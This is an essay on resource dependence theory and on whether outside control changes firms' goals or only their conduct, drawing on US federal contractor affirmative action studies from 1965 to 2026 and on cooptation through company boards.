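# Resource dependence theory and outside control of firms' objectives

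## What resource dependence theory says

Resource dependence theory, which comes from sociology and management studies, is the view that an organisation's behaviour follows largely from its need for things that outsiders control, such as money, materials, sales and permits. Those outsiders (suppliers, customers, financiers, governments) are its resource holders. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed much of the theory at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) is its standard statement. It covers both how outsiders come to control what an organisation does and how managers try to loosen that control.

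Pfeffer and Salancik thought that knowing who could cut off a firm's resources would often explain its conduct better than the usual starting point, the firm's own goal, which is most often taken to be profit. Part of their evidence concerned leaders, who would be expected to put a firm's goals into practice. They cited studies from 1972 and 1977 of what happens when a new manager or mayor takes over. According to Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008), differences between individuals accounted for only a marginal share of the variation in these studies, compared with differences in the organisation's surroundings. On this view, even sacking a chairman is partly a signal to resource holders, and it may persuade shareholders to leave their money in even if it changes little inside the company.

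Pfeffer and Salancik were arguing against economists, who explained mergers and shared directors by efficiency. According to *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009), they held that managers want their organisation to survive, to have stable dealings with its partners, and to have autonomy, meaning freedom to decide how to use its resources without regard to outside demands. When power and profit conflict, managers often choose power. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, a set of university lecture notes by Jaquette, gives the example of a carmaker that buys an iron mine. This looks like a poor investment, since carmakers are not good at mining, but it makes more sense if the managers mainly worry that someone might stop selling them iron.

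The discussion so far concerns firms' conduct, and whether outside control also changes their goals is a harder question. If a customer or a ministry can make a firm do something, the managers may have come to want it themselves, or they may intend to stop once no one is checking. The question is much the same for a US defence contractor in the 1970s as for an AI developer in 2026.

### Power as the other side's dependence

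The idea of power underneath the theory is older than the theory. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" in general. To state that X has power is empty, he argued, until one adds over whom. His rule for any two parties A and B is an equation:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds with A and B swapped, so each can have power over the other at the same time. B depends more on A the more B cares about the things A can help or hinder, and less the more easily B can get those things elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by switching. Emerson noticed that these two factors resemble demand and supply, but he avoided the economic terms because he wanted the rule to cover friends, parents and nations as well as builders who need a loan.

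Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. A can therefore have power without using it, and that power becomes visible only when A asks for something B would rather not do. A researcher who finds no conflict between a firm and its largest customer cannot conclude that the customer has no power, because the firm may already be doing whatever the customer would have asked for.

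Power can also shift without either party doing anything to the other. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns as equals. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the original playmate less, and Emerson expected him to gradually dominate, even though the other child's wishes and abilities have not changed. Similarly, a supplier loses power over its main customer when that customer finds another source.

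Pfeffer and Salancik extended this rule from persons to organisations and identified three determinants of dependence. One is the importance of the resource, which Jaquette divides into two parts in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*. The first is the share of the organisation's total inputs or outputs that the exchange makes up. The second is criticality, which is whether the organisation could keep going without the resource. Steel is a larger share of a carmaker's inputs than of a computer maker's. Electricity is a small share of most offices' spending, but few offices could work a day without it.

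Another determinant is discretion, which is how far the resource holder can decide who gets the resource and on what terms. Ownership gives discretion, but people can also have it without owning the resource. A secretary can decide who sees the boss, workers who run the machines can slow them down, and a regulator can write the rules under which others hold or use the resource. The last determinant is concentration, meaning how few hands the resource is in. The fewer holders there are, the harder it is to replace one with another. Monopolies and cartels raise concentration, and regulation can too.

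No one gains much control unless the determinants coincide. An electricity company may supply something critical and have no local competitor, but it has little say over how its customers run their businesses because it cannot simply refuse to sell to them. Even a firm that badly needs a resource may hardly notice the need while supply is ample and steady. It becomes vulnerable when the supply might change.

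### When an organisation complies

From this base Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions under which an organisation will comply with an outside demand. They are easier to remember in groups. Four concern the resource:

- The organisation gets some resource from the party making the demand.
- The resource is a critical or important part of its operation.
- That party controls who gets the resource or how they use it, and the organisation has no other source.
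- The organisation has no similar hold in return, over something critical to that party.

Three concern the demand:

- The organisation knows about it.
- The organisation does not itself control what the demand is or how the other party words it.
- The other party can see what the organisation does and judge whether it has complied.

The rest concern the organisation's own position:

- It is able to do what the other party asks.
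- Doing so does not conflict with demands from others it depends on.
- It wants to survive.

The group about the resource applies Emerson's rule to organisations. The other two take into account that managers have limited time and information and deal with many parties at once. Nienhüser points out that Pfeffer and Salancik allowed for managers who fail to notice a demand and for resource holders who cannot tell whether anyone has met it. Managers also tend to interpret their surroundings through past experience and training, which can lead a firm to miss a demand that outsiders think obvious.

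Managers can manipulate most of these conditions to evade control. If compliance depends on the resource holder seeing the conduct, managers can restrict information or make it hard to get. If it depends on the resource holder setting the demand, they can supply the criteria it uses to judge them, or the expert who judges them. Jaquette gives the case of a state government that wants a university to admit more low-income students in exchange for funding. The university sets up an outreach programme with a small budget. The state can point to the programme, but admissions stay much the same.

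Managers have a reason to evade even demands that they could easily meet. Giving in reduces the firm's freedom and encourages further demands, because outsiders judge their chances by what worked last time. Nienhüser calls organisations that give in "meek". This prediction is a slight problem for outsiders who want lasting influence, because a firm that expects each concession to lead to another has a reason to resist the early ones.

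### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

Each party in a relationship depends on the other. Power imbalance is the difference between the two dependences, and mutual dependence is their sum. Emerson had already defined similar measures. He called the difference a party's power advantage and the average of the two dependences the relationship's "cohesion".

Suppose a supplier sells 40% of its output to one buyer and the rest to many small customers. The buyer gets 10% of its inputs from this supplier. If we take these shares as rough measures of dependence, the supplier's dependence on the buyer is 40 and the buyer's dependence on the supplier is 10. The power imbalance is the difference, 30 points in the buyer's favour, and mutual dependence is the sum, 50.

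Now the supplier finds a second large customer. It might expand, making 60 extra units for the new customer while still selling 40 to the old buyer, who then takes a quarter of its output of 160. Or it might keep output at 100 and divert 20 of the old buyer's units to the new customer. The old buyer then takes 20% of the supplier's output, gets only 5% of its own inputs from the supplier, and makes up the shortfall elsewhere.

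| | Supplier's dependence on buyer | Buyer's dependence on supplier | Power imbalance (difference) | Mutual dependence (sum) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4 |
| Supplier expands for the new customer | 25 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 2.5 |
| Supplier diverts goods to the new customer | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 4 |

The power imbalance halves in both cases. Mutual dependence falls further when the supplier diverts goods, because each side has then moved half its business with the other elsewhere. The last column gives the larger dependence divided by the smaller, which is how some studies measure imbalance. By that measure, the supplier that diverted goods has gained nothing, because it still depends on the buyer four times as much as the buyer depends on it. I would not treat either measure as correct in general, but a finding about "imbalance" can depend on which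 one the researcher picked.

Power imbalance and mutual dependence can also move in opposite directions. If the buyer came to rely on the supplier for 40% of its inputs, the imbalance would disappear, and mutual dependence would rise from 50 to 80. Emerson insisted that this kind of balance does not cancel power, because each party can still seriously harm the other. Davis and Cobb give the familiar example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors needed Fisher Body's car bodies, which it could not get in volume elsewhere, and Fisher Body needed General Motors, which bought most of what it made.

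Gulati and Sytch (2007), in *Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence in Interorganizational Relationships*, argued that earlier work had neglected the close ties that grow out of joint dependence. So when they studied two large US carmakers and their suppliers, they measured the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other separately from the sum. The distinction also matters when firms try to escape dependence by merging. Casciaro and Piskorski found that mutual dependence drives mergers, while power imbalance hinders them.

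Shares of sales and purchases are a crude measure of dependence, though, because they reflect the size of an exchange but not its criticality. The buyer's 10% might be a valve its production line can't run without, in which case the buyer is far more dependent than that figure suggests. The supplier's 40% might overstate its dependence if three other buyers would take the goods right away. Researchers who wanted numbers for many firms at once often fell back on government statistics about whole industries, which showed how concentrated each one was and how much it bought from the others.

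### The firm as a coalition

Pfeffer and Salancik argue that people and groups have goals but organisations do not. They describe an organisation as a shifting set of coalitions whose members can want different things, as long as each gets enough out of taking part. They took the idea of a dominant coalition, the groups whose interests a decision has to take into account, from Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 work on decision-making in firms. Groups look for allies and offer something in return for their support. Some members of the dominant coalition may be outside the organisation's formal boundary.

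Within that coalition, the groups that bring in resources the organisation values and cannot easily get elsewhere have the most influence. According to Jaquette, who taught at the University of Arizona, federal research money in science and engineering was the university's largest source of revenue and prestige, and scientists and engineers had more influence over decisions than other faculty. At public universities that come to depend on tuition fees, the head of student enrolment gains influence. Dependence on outside resources therefore helps to determine whose wishes within the organisation are treated as the organisation's own.

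Coalition members make conflicting demands, and so do resource holders. A bank may want a supplier to protect its margins while the largest customer wants lower prices and a regulator wants more spent on safety. No firm can fully satisfy all of them. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) argue in *More than a Metaphor* that this is the most distinctive insight in the 1978 book and the one that later researchers neglected most. Pfeffer and Salancik described the manager's task as managing the coalition to keep enough support coming in despite conflicting demands.

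Conflict among resource holders makes a manager's job harder but also gives the manager some choice. A firm with several resource holders can cite one's demand as a reason to refuse another's, or deal with the most urgent demands first and let the others wait, whereas a firm with only one has little to bargain with. Meeting one demand sometimes also eases pressure from other resource holders, a possibility that Wry and colleagues trace to a 1981 study by Aharoni and co-workers. How much choice the manager has depends on how evenly matched the resource holders are. If one of them buys 80% of the firm's output, the firm can face many conflicting demands and still have almost no choice about which to meet.

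### Ways of loosening the hold

Emerson's definition of dependence allows exactly four ways to balance an unequal relationship. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to care more about what the weaker one provides, or lose its other sources. Emerson's example of the last is the trade union, where workers bargain together and leave the employer with nobody else to hire.

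Pfeffer and Salancik turned this into a much longer catalogue for organisations. Davis and Cobb boil the advice down to choosing the device that binds the firm least while still reducing its uncertainty and dependence. In roughly that order, the main responses are these:

- A firm can find alternatives, such as a second supplier or a new group of customers. This costs no freedom, but it is hard when the resource is specialised. Growing larger also helps, because large firms can resist pressure for longer and have more influence over prices and regulators.
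- It can join an association, typically a trade association, which gathers information, sets standards and bargains or lobbies for its members together.
- It can form an alliance with the resource holder, an agreement to share knowledge or coordinate some activity. In a joint venture the partners go further and create a new organisation between them.
- It can offer the resource holder a seat on its board. This is cooptation, a term from Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the hope is that the newcomer acquires a stake in the firm's survival. Where the person also sits on another firm's board, the tie between the two firms is an interlocking directorate.
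- It can merge. Buying a supplier or distributor brings a vital exchange inside the firm, buying a competitor makes customers more dependent on it, and buying into an unrelated business makes any one resource holder matter less.

Political action, the last item in the catalogue, is hard to place on this scale. Pfeffer and Salancik treated it as the recourse of firms that cannot manage a dependence directly by the other methods. These firms may try to change the rules through lobbying, donations or hiring people from government, so that the law blocks a rival or limits a regulator's discretion.

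Every option from the association onwards requires a firm to give up some of its freedom to act alone in return for steadier dealings with a partner. Scott and Davis (2007), in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and certainty. For example, a director from the bank may help the firm secure its next loan, but will also have views on how the firm spends it. Mergers sacrifice the most autonomy and are sometimes illegal, so managers should turn to them late.

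Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall, but complains that Pfeffer and Salancik gave an illustrated catalogue of responses without deriving which one a firm will choose in which circumstances. This weakness affects every attempt to test the theory, because a dependent firm's behavior fits whether it complies, evades the demand or buys the supplier. The rule about picking the least binding device helps somewhat, but only for someone who can tell beforehand which devices would have worked. The ten conditions of compliance are easier to test, since a firm that met nearly all of them and still refused would count against the theory.

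Scholars have also tested the theory less than its fame suggests. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in leading journals that cited the 1978 book. Of these, 1,442 cited it without engaging with its argument, and 88 tested it. The tests mostly supported the theory, though results for boards of directors were more mixed. They focused on the tactics in the catalogue, so they are better evidence of how firms handle dependence than of how dependence affects their goals.

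### Accommodation and goal change

When a firm does what a resource holder wants, the reason may be accommodation, which means the firm complies only while the resource is at stake or the holder can observe its conduct. It may instead be goal change, a change in what the firm pursues that continues after the pressure ends. Under the coalition view, a firm's "goal" can only mean what its dominant coalition keeps choosing when it could choose otherwise.

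The ten conditions mostly describe accommodation. If the firm loses the resource, or the resource holder can no longer observe what the firm does, a condition for compliance is no longer met. Something further has to happen before the firm adopts a demand as its own goal, and there are two possible explanations in the literature for how this happens.

A weaker party that repeatedly has to do something unpleasant may change its values until doing it no longer hurts, as children do when they adopt their parents' rules. Emerson called this process cost reduction and distinguished it from a gain in power. The party no longer finds that one demand painful, but it is as dependent as before and remains open to the next demand. A firm can therefore adopt its customer's priorities and still depend on that customer, or become independent without changing its priorities.

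An institution's goals can also change without anyone in it changing their views, if influence passes to people with different values. Suppose federal research money runs out and a university turns to private donors and to students from other states. On Jaquette's account, the people who bring in the new money gain influence over the university's mission, and their values may differ from those of the scientists who had that influence before. In companies, Pfeffer and Salancik thought outside control worked partly through the choice of executives, because those with power over a firm use it to favour candidates who will protect their position, and people tend to prefer candidates with backgrounds like their own.

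Three tests help to tell accommodation from goal change, and each removes one of the conditions for compliance to see whether the conduct continues.

The most direct way to tell whether a firm has changed its goals or is only accommodating an outsider is to see what it does when the resource is withdrawn or no longer needed. If a supplier drops its largest customer's quality programme a month after the contract ends, it was accommodating the customer. If the supplier keeps the programme, the reason is harder to identify. It may have already paid for the machines and training, so that stopping would save nothing. Another customer may want the same programme, or the managers may hope to win the contract back. Conduct that continues for years and keeps costing money is better evidence of a changed goal than conduct that lasts a quarter.

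Conduct that the resource holder cannot observe is also useful evidence. Researchers can compare the visible and hidden parts of a firm's response to the same demand, such as a published policy and the budget behind it. A university that advertises its outreach programme but gives it little money has only accommodated the state. Firms usually hide such conduct from researchers too, so the evidence tends to come late, through audits, lawsuits or leaks.

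The remaining test is how a firm acts when its resource holders disagree. A firm that is only accommodating them should side with whichever party it depends on most, and switch sides when its dependence shifts. If its managers side with a party it depends on less and accept the loss, they are probably pursuing an objective of their own. But they may have misjudged which party the firm depends on most, or expect to need a different resource later, so one such choice is weak evidence. Several such choices, made under different resource holders and at a real loss, would be hard to explain as accommodation.

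## US government contractors and whom they employ, 1965 to 2026

The US government buys from so many firms that a condition in its contracts reaches a large part of the private economy. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson used this buying power to influence whom those firms hired. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already banned discrimination by all but the smallest private employers. Johnson's Executive Order 11246 also required federal contractors to take "affirmative action", meaning active efforts to prevent discrimination. A second order extended this requirement to women in 1967. President Donald Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025 and began using federal contracts to restrict diversity programmes.

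*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) describes the rules for contractors. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no government work. The plan compared the minorities and women employed in each job group with those qualified and available in the area. If there were too few, the firm had to set numerical goals with a timetable and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. It also had to keep records of applicants, hires, promotions and dismissals, which officials could inspect.

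On paper this met most of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance, since the government controlled the contracts, put its demand in writing and could check the result. In practice officials checked few firms and punished fewer. The heaviest penalty was debarment, a ban on further contracts. Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984) counted only 26 debarments since the programme began, and none outside construction before 1974.

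### Letters from women and investments in Israel

Pfeffer and Salancik used US defence contractors as one of two case studies in their 1978 book. The study, which Salancik also published on his own in 1979, looked at how contractors replied to women seeking employment, and treated a positive reply as a sign of willingness to comply with affirmative action for women. Contractors that depended more on the government tended to reply more positively, and the correlation was strong. Officials had started enforcing the rules on women only around 1974, so the demand was still fairly new.

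A friendly letter takes a firm little effort, though, and goes to someone who might complain about an unfriendly one. It doesn't show whether the woman got a job. Firms that sell a lot to the government may also have larger personnel departments, which answer everyone's letters better.

In the other case study, managers stated how much of their return they would give up to invest in a development area that the Israeli government had created. Managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government were willing to give up more. This is better evidence for the theory, because the managers were willing to accept a worse investment. But they may still have been thinking of profit, since a firm that sells half its output to a ministry could reasonably accept a poor return on one factory to protect those sales. The managers were also answering a hypothetical question and had not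 yet spent any money.

### What happened to hiring

The best evidence on hiring itself comes from the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report the race and sex of their workforce to the government each year. Leonard matched the 1974 and 1980 forms of 68,690 establishments, which together had more than 16 million employees. He compared federal contractors' establishments with the rest, adjusting for size, growth, industry, region and the initial make-up of the workforce.

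Black men's share of employment rose by 0.82 percentage points more at contractors than at non-contractors. It rose by about one further point at establishments where officials had carried out a compliance review. Those establishments accounted for only 17.4% of contractors' employment, so the total effect across all contractors was about one percentage point over the six years, or 14% of black men's initial share. The corresponding gain was 11% for black women and 2% for white women.

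Leonard also found little sign that the government had simply been buying from firms that already hired this way. Establishments with the highest proportion of white men in 1974 were more likely to be contractors in 1980. The reviews made a larger difference than contractor status alone for nearly every group, which fits Pfeffer and Salancik's condition that the resource holder must be able to see what the firm does.

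The small gain for white women weakens the case for treating the defence contractors' letters as evidence about jobs, and later research weakens it further. Miller found a minimal effect on women's employment. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, found that contracting reduced white women's share on average between 1973 and 2003, though black women gained. These studies cover different firms and mostly later years, so they can't show that the firms that wrote encouraging letters failed to hire, but they do suggest that such letters are a poor guide to hiring. The effect may have been weak because enforcement concentrated on race, or because women's employment was growing quickly everywhere, which left little for contracts to add.

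### After the contract ends

Firms gain and lose government contracts, and a firm's obligation ends when it loses its last one. The programme is therefore an unusually good test of whether firms keep complying after the pressure ends.

Leonard's own model predicted that the effects of affirmative action would not last after the programme ended. He treated it as a tax on employing white men, and once a tax ends, a firm has no reason to keep avoiding it. In a note, however, he allowed that a temporary programme might have permanent effects if employers had wrongly assumed that minorities and women were less capable, because the programme would lead employers to discover the mistake sooner.

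About 11% of the establishments that were contractors in 1974 no longer were in 1980. Black men had gained less at these establishments than at those that remained contractors, but more than at those that became contractors late or never did. Leonard thought this was because workforces and personnel policies were slow to change. But he had data only for 1974 and 1980, so the gains at departing establishments could all have come before they left. Some may not have left at all, since better record-keeping could explain part of the apparent change in contractor status.

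Kurtulus could follow firms more closely, using yearly forms from more than 100,000 of them. Most of the increase in the groups that benefited came within four years of a firm's first contract, and it persisted after the firm stopped being a contractor. This is weak evidence against pure accommodation, because a firm usually keeps the people it has hired until they leave, and it can do so without any commitment to a goal.

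Miller's result is harder to explain by the cost of hiring and firing. He used data from 1978 to 2004 to track establishments before and after they entered the programme, and after they left it. The black share of an establishment's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after it first came under the rules, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after it was last a contractor. The effect was still visible more than a decade later. Hiring and firing costs could explain why the share stayed level, but its continued rise means the firms were still hiring differently.

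Miller and Kurtulus disagree about the size of the effect. Miller reads the 2016 published version of Kurtulus's study as implying that the black share rises immediately by less than 0.1 points, and that this rise disappears within about four years of gaining a contract. He thinks their estimates differ because they used different comparison groups. If former contractors go on hiring more black workers, a study that counts them as non-contractors will underestimate the effect. Miller compared establishments that had ever held a contract with those that never had. That seems the better comparison if the effect persists, although it still assumes that firms did not win or lose contracts for reasons connected with their hiring.

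A former contractor might also keep up its hiring because it hopes to return. Miller checked two versions of this idea:

- Managers may think that a higher black share helps to win contracts. The rules gave no such advantage, and an establishment's black share did not predict whether it would become a contractor. Former contractors were also about as likely to win a future contract as establishments that had never held one.
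- Managers may keep the new practices going because restarting them later would be expensive. In that case the effect should last longest at firms that expect to return. It lasted just as well at firms that never won another contract as at those that did, which counts against this version if managers had a reasonable idea of their chances.

Neither check can show what managers were thinking, but together they make it unlikely that most of the persistence came from firms accommodating the government in anticipation of their next contract.

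### A better way of choosing applicants

Miller argues that part of the explanation is screening, by which he means everything a firm does to pick good workers from the people available. The rules gave contractors a reason to spend money on screening. They could train personnel specialists, develop job tests, or build relations with schools and employment agencies they had not used before. Much of that spending can't be undone, so the better methods remain after the contract ends.

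He builds on a 1972 model by the economist Edmund Phelps, in which an employer discriminates because it has poor information, without any dislike of a group. Suppose an employer thinks that applicants from some group have an average ability of 50, and it hires anyone it expects to reach 65. An applicant scores 80 on its test. If the employer trusted the test completely, it would put her ability at 80. It knows the test is unreliable, so it moves its estimate towards the average for her group:

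estimate = (1 − r) × group average + r × test score

Here r is the reliability of the test, between 0 and 1. If r is 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62, and the employer turns her down. If a better test raises r to 0.7, the estimate becomes 71 and she gets the job. When an employer is worse at judging one group than another, strong candidates from that group are rejected most often, even if both groups are equally able.

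In earlier models, employers could comply with affirmative action only by lowering the hiring standard for the protected group, and they would want to raise it again as soon as they could. In Miller's model, an employer can also find more people who meet the old standard. Affirmative action gives it more reason to do this, because it has to hire more people from a group whose applicants it has trouble assessing.

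On this account, the government permanently changed the firm's methods but not its goal. The firm was looking for productive workers before it had a contract, and still is. Miller points out that if former contractors keep using these methods when they no longer have to, they presumably find them profitable. The most direct of the three tests for telling goal change from accommodation was whether the conduct continues after the pressure ends. But it can also continue because of something the firm learned while under pressure.

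The evidence for screening is only suggestive, and Miller could not rule out other explanations. Employers may have revised their beliefs about black workers, as Leonard had speculated. Black employees may also prefer workplaces with more black colleagues, or work better in them, so that the first hires attract others. Managers could have come to value a more mixed workforce for its own sake. That would be goal change in the full sense, but researchers could not distinguish it from better screening using the EEO-1 forms.

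A firm that creates a personnel department to satisfy the government adds a group to its internal coalition, and that group may keep pressing for the policies the government wanted. The data do not show whether this happened often.

Federal courts imposed racial hiring quotas on some police departments in the 1970s. Miller cites a 2012 study by two other economists, Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal, who found that black officers' share stopped growing after the court orders ended but did not fall. At private contractors, the black share of employees kept growing after the federal pressure ended. Continued growth may therefore depend on whether the pressure leaves an employer with a method that it has its own reasons to use.

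### When nobody checks

The government's formal demand stayed the same from one president to the next, but enforcement changed. After 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration tried to rescind the order and, when that failed, weakened its enforcement. Between 1979 and 1985 the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which enforced the order, lost 10% of its staff and 20% of its budget, and it rarely imposed sanctions. Kurtulus found that the relative gains at contractors were fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and then slowed considerably. Contracts were presumably worth as much to firms as before, so firms seem to have accommodated the government less as scrutiny weakened. Miller, however, finds a substantial effect after the cuts as well.

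By the 2000s the effect of gaining a contract seems to have disappeared. In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) linked contracts and audits to the employment records of workers in 18 states and the District of Columbia for 2001 to 2014. Becoming a contractor had no detectable effect on the share of minority workers, or on their share of new hires. The largest increase consistent with their estimates was about 0.65% of the existing share, which would raise a minority share of 20% to 20.13%.

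Winning a contract can change a firm's hiring regardless of the rules, because the firm has new work to do. So Amano-Patiño and colleagues also compared contractors just above and below the $50,000 threshold at which a written plan became compulsory. The plan made no detectable difference either. Audits also made no detectable difference, whereas Leonard had found that reviews were the most effective part of the programme in the 1970s.

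To test whether the rules had no effect because firms had already fixed the problem, Amano-Patiño and colleagues looked separately at firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their local benchmark. They again found no effect, and conclude that firms were not complying and that enforcement was too weak to make them. The agency audited about 1% of contractors a year, and its staff shrank by 28% between 2001 and 2010. These are draft results, and partly descriptive for the firms below their benchmark, but they fit the theory well. The government was still an enormous customer, but this gave it little influence once firms learned that it seldom checked whether they complied.

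They also limit how widely Miller's finding applies. If better screening pays for itself, new contractors in the 2000s had as much reason to adopt it as earlier ones, yet their hiring did not change. Perhaps most large firms had modern personnel departments by then. Or a firm may need strong pressure before it invests in better screening, even if the investment later proves worthwhile.

### Clients who see the staff

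A private customer that deals with a supplier's staff every week can press for the same kind of change without inspectors. Beckman and Phillips (2005), in *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, studied the largest US law firms and the listed companies that named them as legal counsel. They asked whether a law firm increased its number of women partners faster when its clients had women in charge.

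Law firms promoted more women when a client had a woman as its chief lawyer, its chief executive or a member of its board. The effect was stronger at law firms with few clients, as resource dependence theory predicts, because each client then matters more. Some of the pressure was open, as when DuPont, the chemicals company, actively promoted the advancement of women at the law firms that represented it. In other cases a law firm may have promoted women without being asked, because it thought the client would like it. The results also supported another explanation, that people tend to prefer working with others like themselves.

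Making someone a partner commits a law firm to much more than writing an encouraging letter does. Partners share in the firm's income and help to run it, and they usually remain when a client leaves. A firm that promotes women only to please a client therefore also changes who will decide on later promotions. Pfeffer and Salancik's coalition view allows for this kind of goal change, in which influence passes to different people and nobody has to change their mind. The link between clients and promotions shows that dependence can change who makes decisions, but not that the new partners went on to make different ones.

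### The demand reverses

Trump revoked Johnson's order through Executive Order 14173 on 21 January 2025, the day after he took office. *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, a memorandum by Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy from the law firm Orrick, reports that the new order made contractors certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law. The order did not define which programmes violated the law. The administration holds that many DEI activities are themselves racial discrimination.

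The more specific Executive Order 14398, of 26 March 2026, requires federal contracts to include a clause in which the contractor promises not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order defines these as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, promotion, training and the choice of suppliers. According to the law firm Cooley, contractors must also let the agency inspect their books on request and report subcontractors that may be in breach, and an agency can cancel the contract of a firm that breaks the clause and exclude it from future ones. In August 2026 the Labor Department completed the reversal with final rules rescinding the old affirmative action requirements (Golden, *Labor Department issues rules axing affirmative action requirements for contractors*, 2026).

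The new clause addresses the monitoring problem that weakened the old order. It requires contractors to accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes them easier to sue under the False Claims Act, a law against lying to obtain government money. Private individuals can bring these suits and normally receive part of what the government recovers. Any employee who knows about a forbidden programme therefore has a financial reason to report it, and the government no longer has to rely on auditing 1% of firms a year.

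In April 2026 IBM paid more than $17 million to settle a case under the same law, without admitting wrongdoing. The government alleged, among other things, that since 2019 IBM had tied bonuses to demographic targets and set race and sex goals for its business units. The 1965 order, which was in force for most of that period, had included numerical goals among its requirements for contractors. But the government alleged that IBM had gone further and taken race and sex into account in employment decisions. A contractor that went too far in meeting the government's earlier demands could therefore face legal action when those demands changed.

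Higher education groups sued to stop the March order, arguing that it was vague and violated free speech. In October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson, in Baltimore, refused to suspend it. According to AiSeek's *Federal Judge Denies Injunction Against Executive Order Limiting Contractor DEI Programs* (2026), a news summary, he read the order as forbidding only intentional discrimination, which was already illegal. The groups' lawyers welcomed this narrow reading although they had lost the motion. On that reading, contractors that drop lawful programmes are doing more than the clause requires, perhaps to avoid a court case over which programmes are lawful.

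In the 1990s, when making such a promise had no downside for them, some employers in Illinois told an advisory committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that they would keep their affirmative action policies whatever happened to the law, because the policies were useful for management.

Large firms have changed what they publish about diversity. Delikat and colleagues found that 97% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US firms, mentioned diversity in their annual reports in 2024. By early 2026, 55% did. The share using the term "DEI" or something similar fell from 90% to 8%. Many of the companies that still wrote about the subject used words such as "inclusion" and "culture" instead.

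These figures cover all large firms, whether or not they sell to the government, and measure only disclosure, so they cannot show that contractors gave up more than other firms or that either group changed whom it hired. Firms without contracts were under pressure too. In February 2026 the head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law wrote to the 500 largest US companies, warning them about DEI programmes. Delikat and colleagues list the importance of federal contracts among several reasons why some industries moved faster than others in 2025, but they do not report contractors separately. Attributing any of the fall to dependence on government sales would require comparing contractors with similar firms that have no contracts, as Leonard did for the 1970s.

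Some critics of DEI think contractors have changed little beyond the wording. Douglas Napier runs 1792 Exchange, a group that campaigns against corporate DEI policies and rates the 100 largest contractors on them. In an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that most had dealt with only the "most outwardly visible elements" and left deeper practices in place. If he is right, this would be decoupling, where an organisation adopts a policy formally without carrying it out. He lists 23 contractors whose chief executives had signed a diversity pledge, ten whose chief executives appeared to support targets for the make-up of their leadership, and smaller numbers with other ties. These examples only weakly support his claim, because none of the counts comes near a majority and a pledge signed years ago may no longer affect anything.

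Even good evidence about contractors' conduct since 2025 would be harder to interpret than Miller's. The firms he studied were free to hire as they liked after losing a contract. The government has released today's contractors from one demand but threatened them with penalties under the opposite demand. A contractor that abandons its programme may never have believed in it, or may have been unwilling to risk losing its largest customer despite believing in it. Quietly keeping a programme at some legal risk is better evidence that a contractor has a goal of its own, although under the October ruling the government may have no power to forbid the programme.

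## Bankers, investors and suppliers on company boards

A banker or supplier with a seat on a firm's board takes part in the firm's decisions, including choosing the chief executive and approving major acquisitions. A government agency, by contrast, puts pressure on its contractors from outside, through contract terms and inspections. Managers who offer a board seat to someone they depend on hope to gain an ally, but the new director may also change what the firm decides.

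### The Tennessee Valley Authority's bargain

Selznick's 1949 study of cooptation, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, was about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. He used "cooptation" to mean bringing new people into any part of an organisation's leadership or policy-making, not just its board, to avert threats to its stability or existence.

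The agency had powerful opponents, including private electricity companies, and needed allies in the valley. It handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers. Harcourt Morgan, one of the agency's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, which ran one of these colleges.

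In return, the farm groups defended the agency's electricity programme. But the people it had let in also used their influence on other matters. According to Selznick, the agency gave up its policy of publicly owning a wide strip of land around its reservoirs and opposed the work of another federal body, the Soil Conservation Service, in the valley.

Pfeffer and Salancik mainly took from this story a tactic that Davis and Cobb describe as trading sovereignty for support. Selznick was at least as interested in what the agency gave up for that support. The agency had given authority to people who shared the farm groups' views, and those people then helped choose its policies. This went beyond accommodating the groups, and on the coalition view it changed the agency's goals.

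Selznick also distinguished formal cooptation, in which the newcomers get a title and some of the responsibility but little say, from informal cooptation, in which they get real power. A seat on a company board could involve either, so knowing that a banker sits on a board doesn't tell us how much influence the banker has.

### Whether boards mirror dependence

If firms use board seats to win over resource holders, their boards should reflect what they depend on. A firm that borrows heavily should have more bankers on its board, and one that depends on government should have more former officials. A firm that depends on many different parties should have a larger board, because it has more of them to win over.

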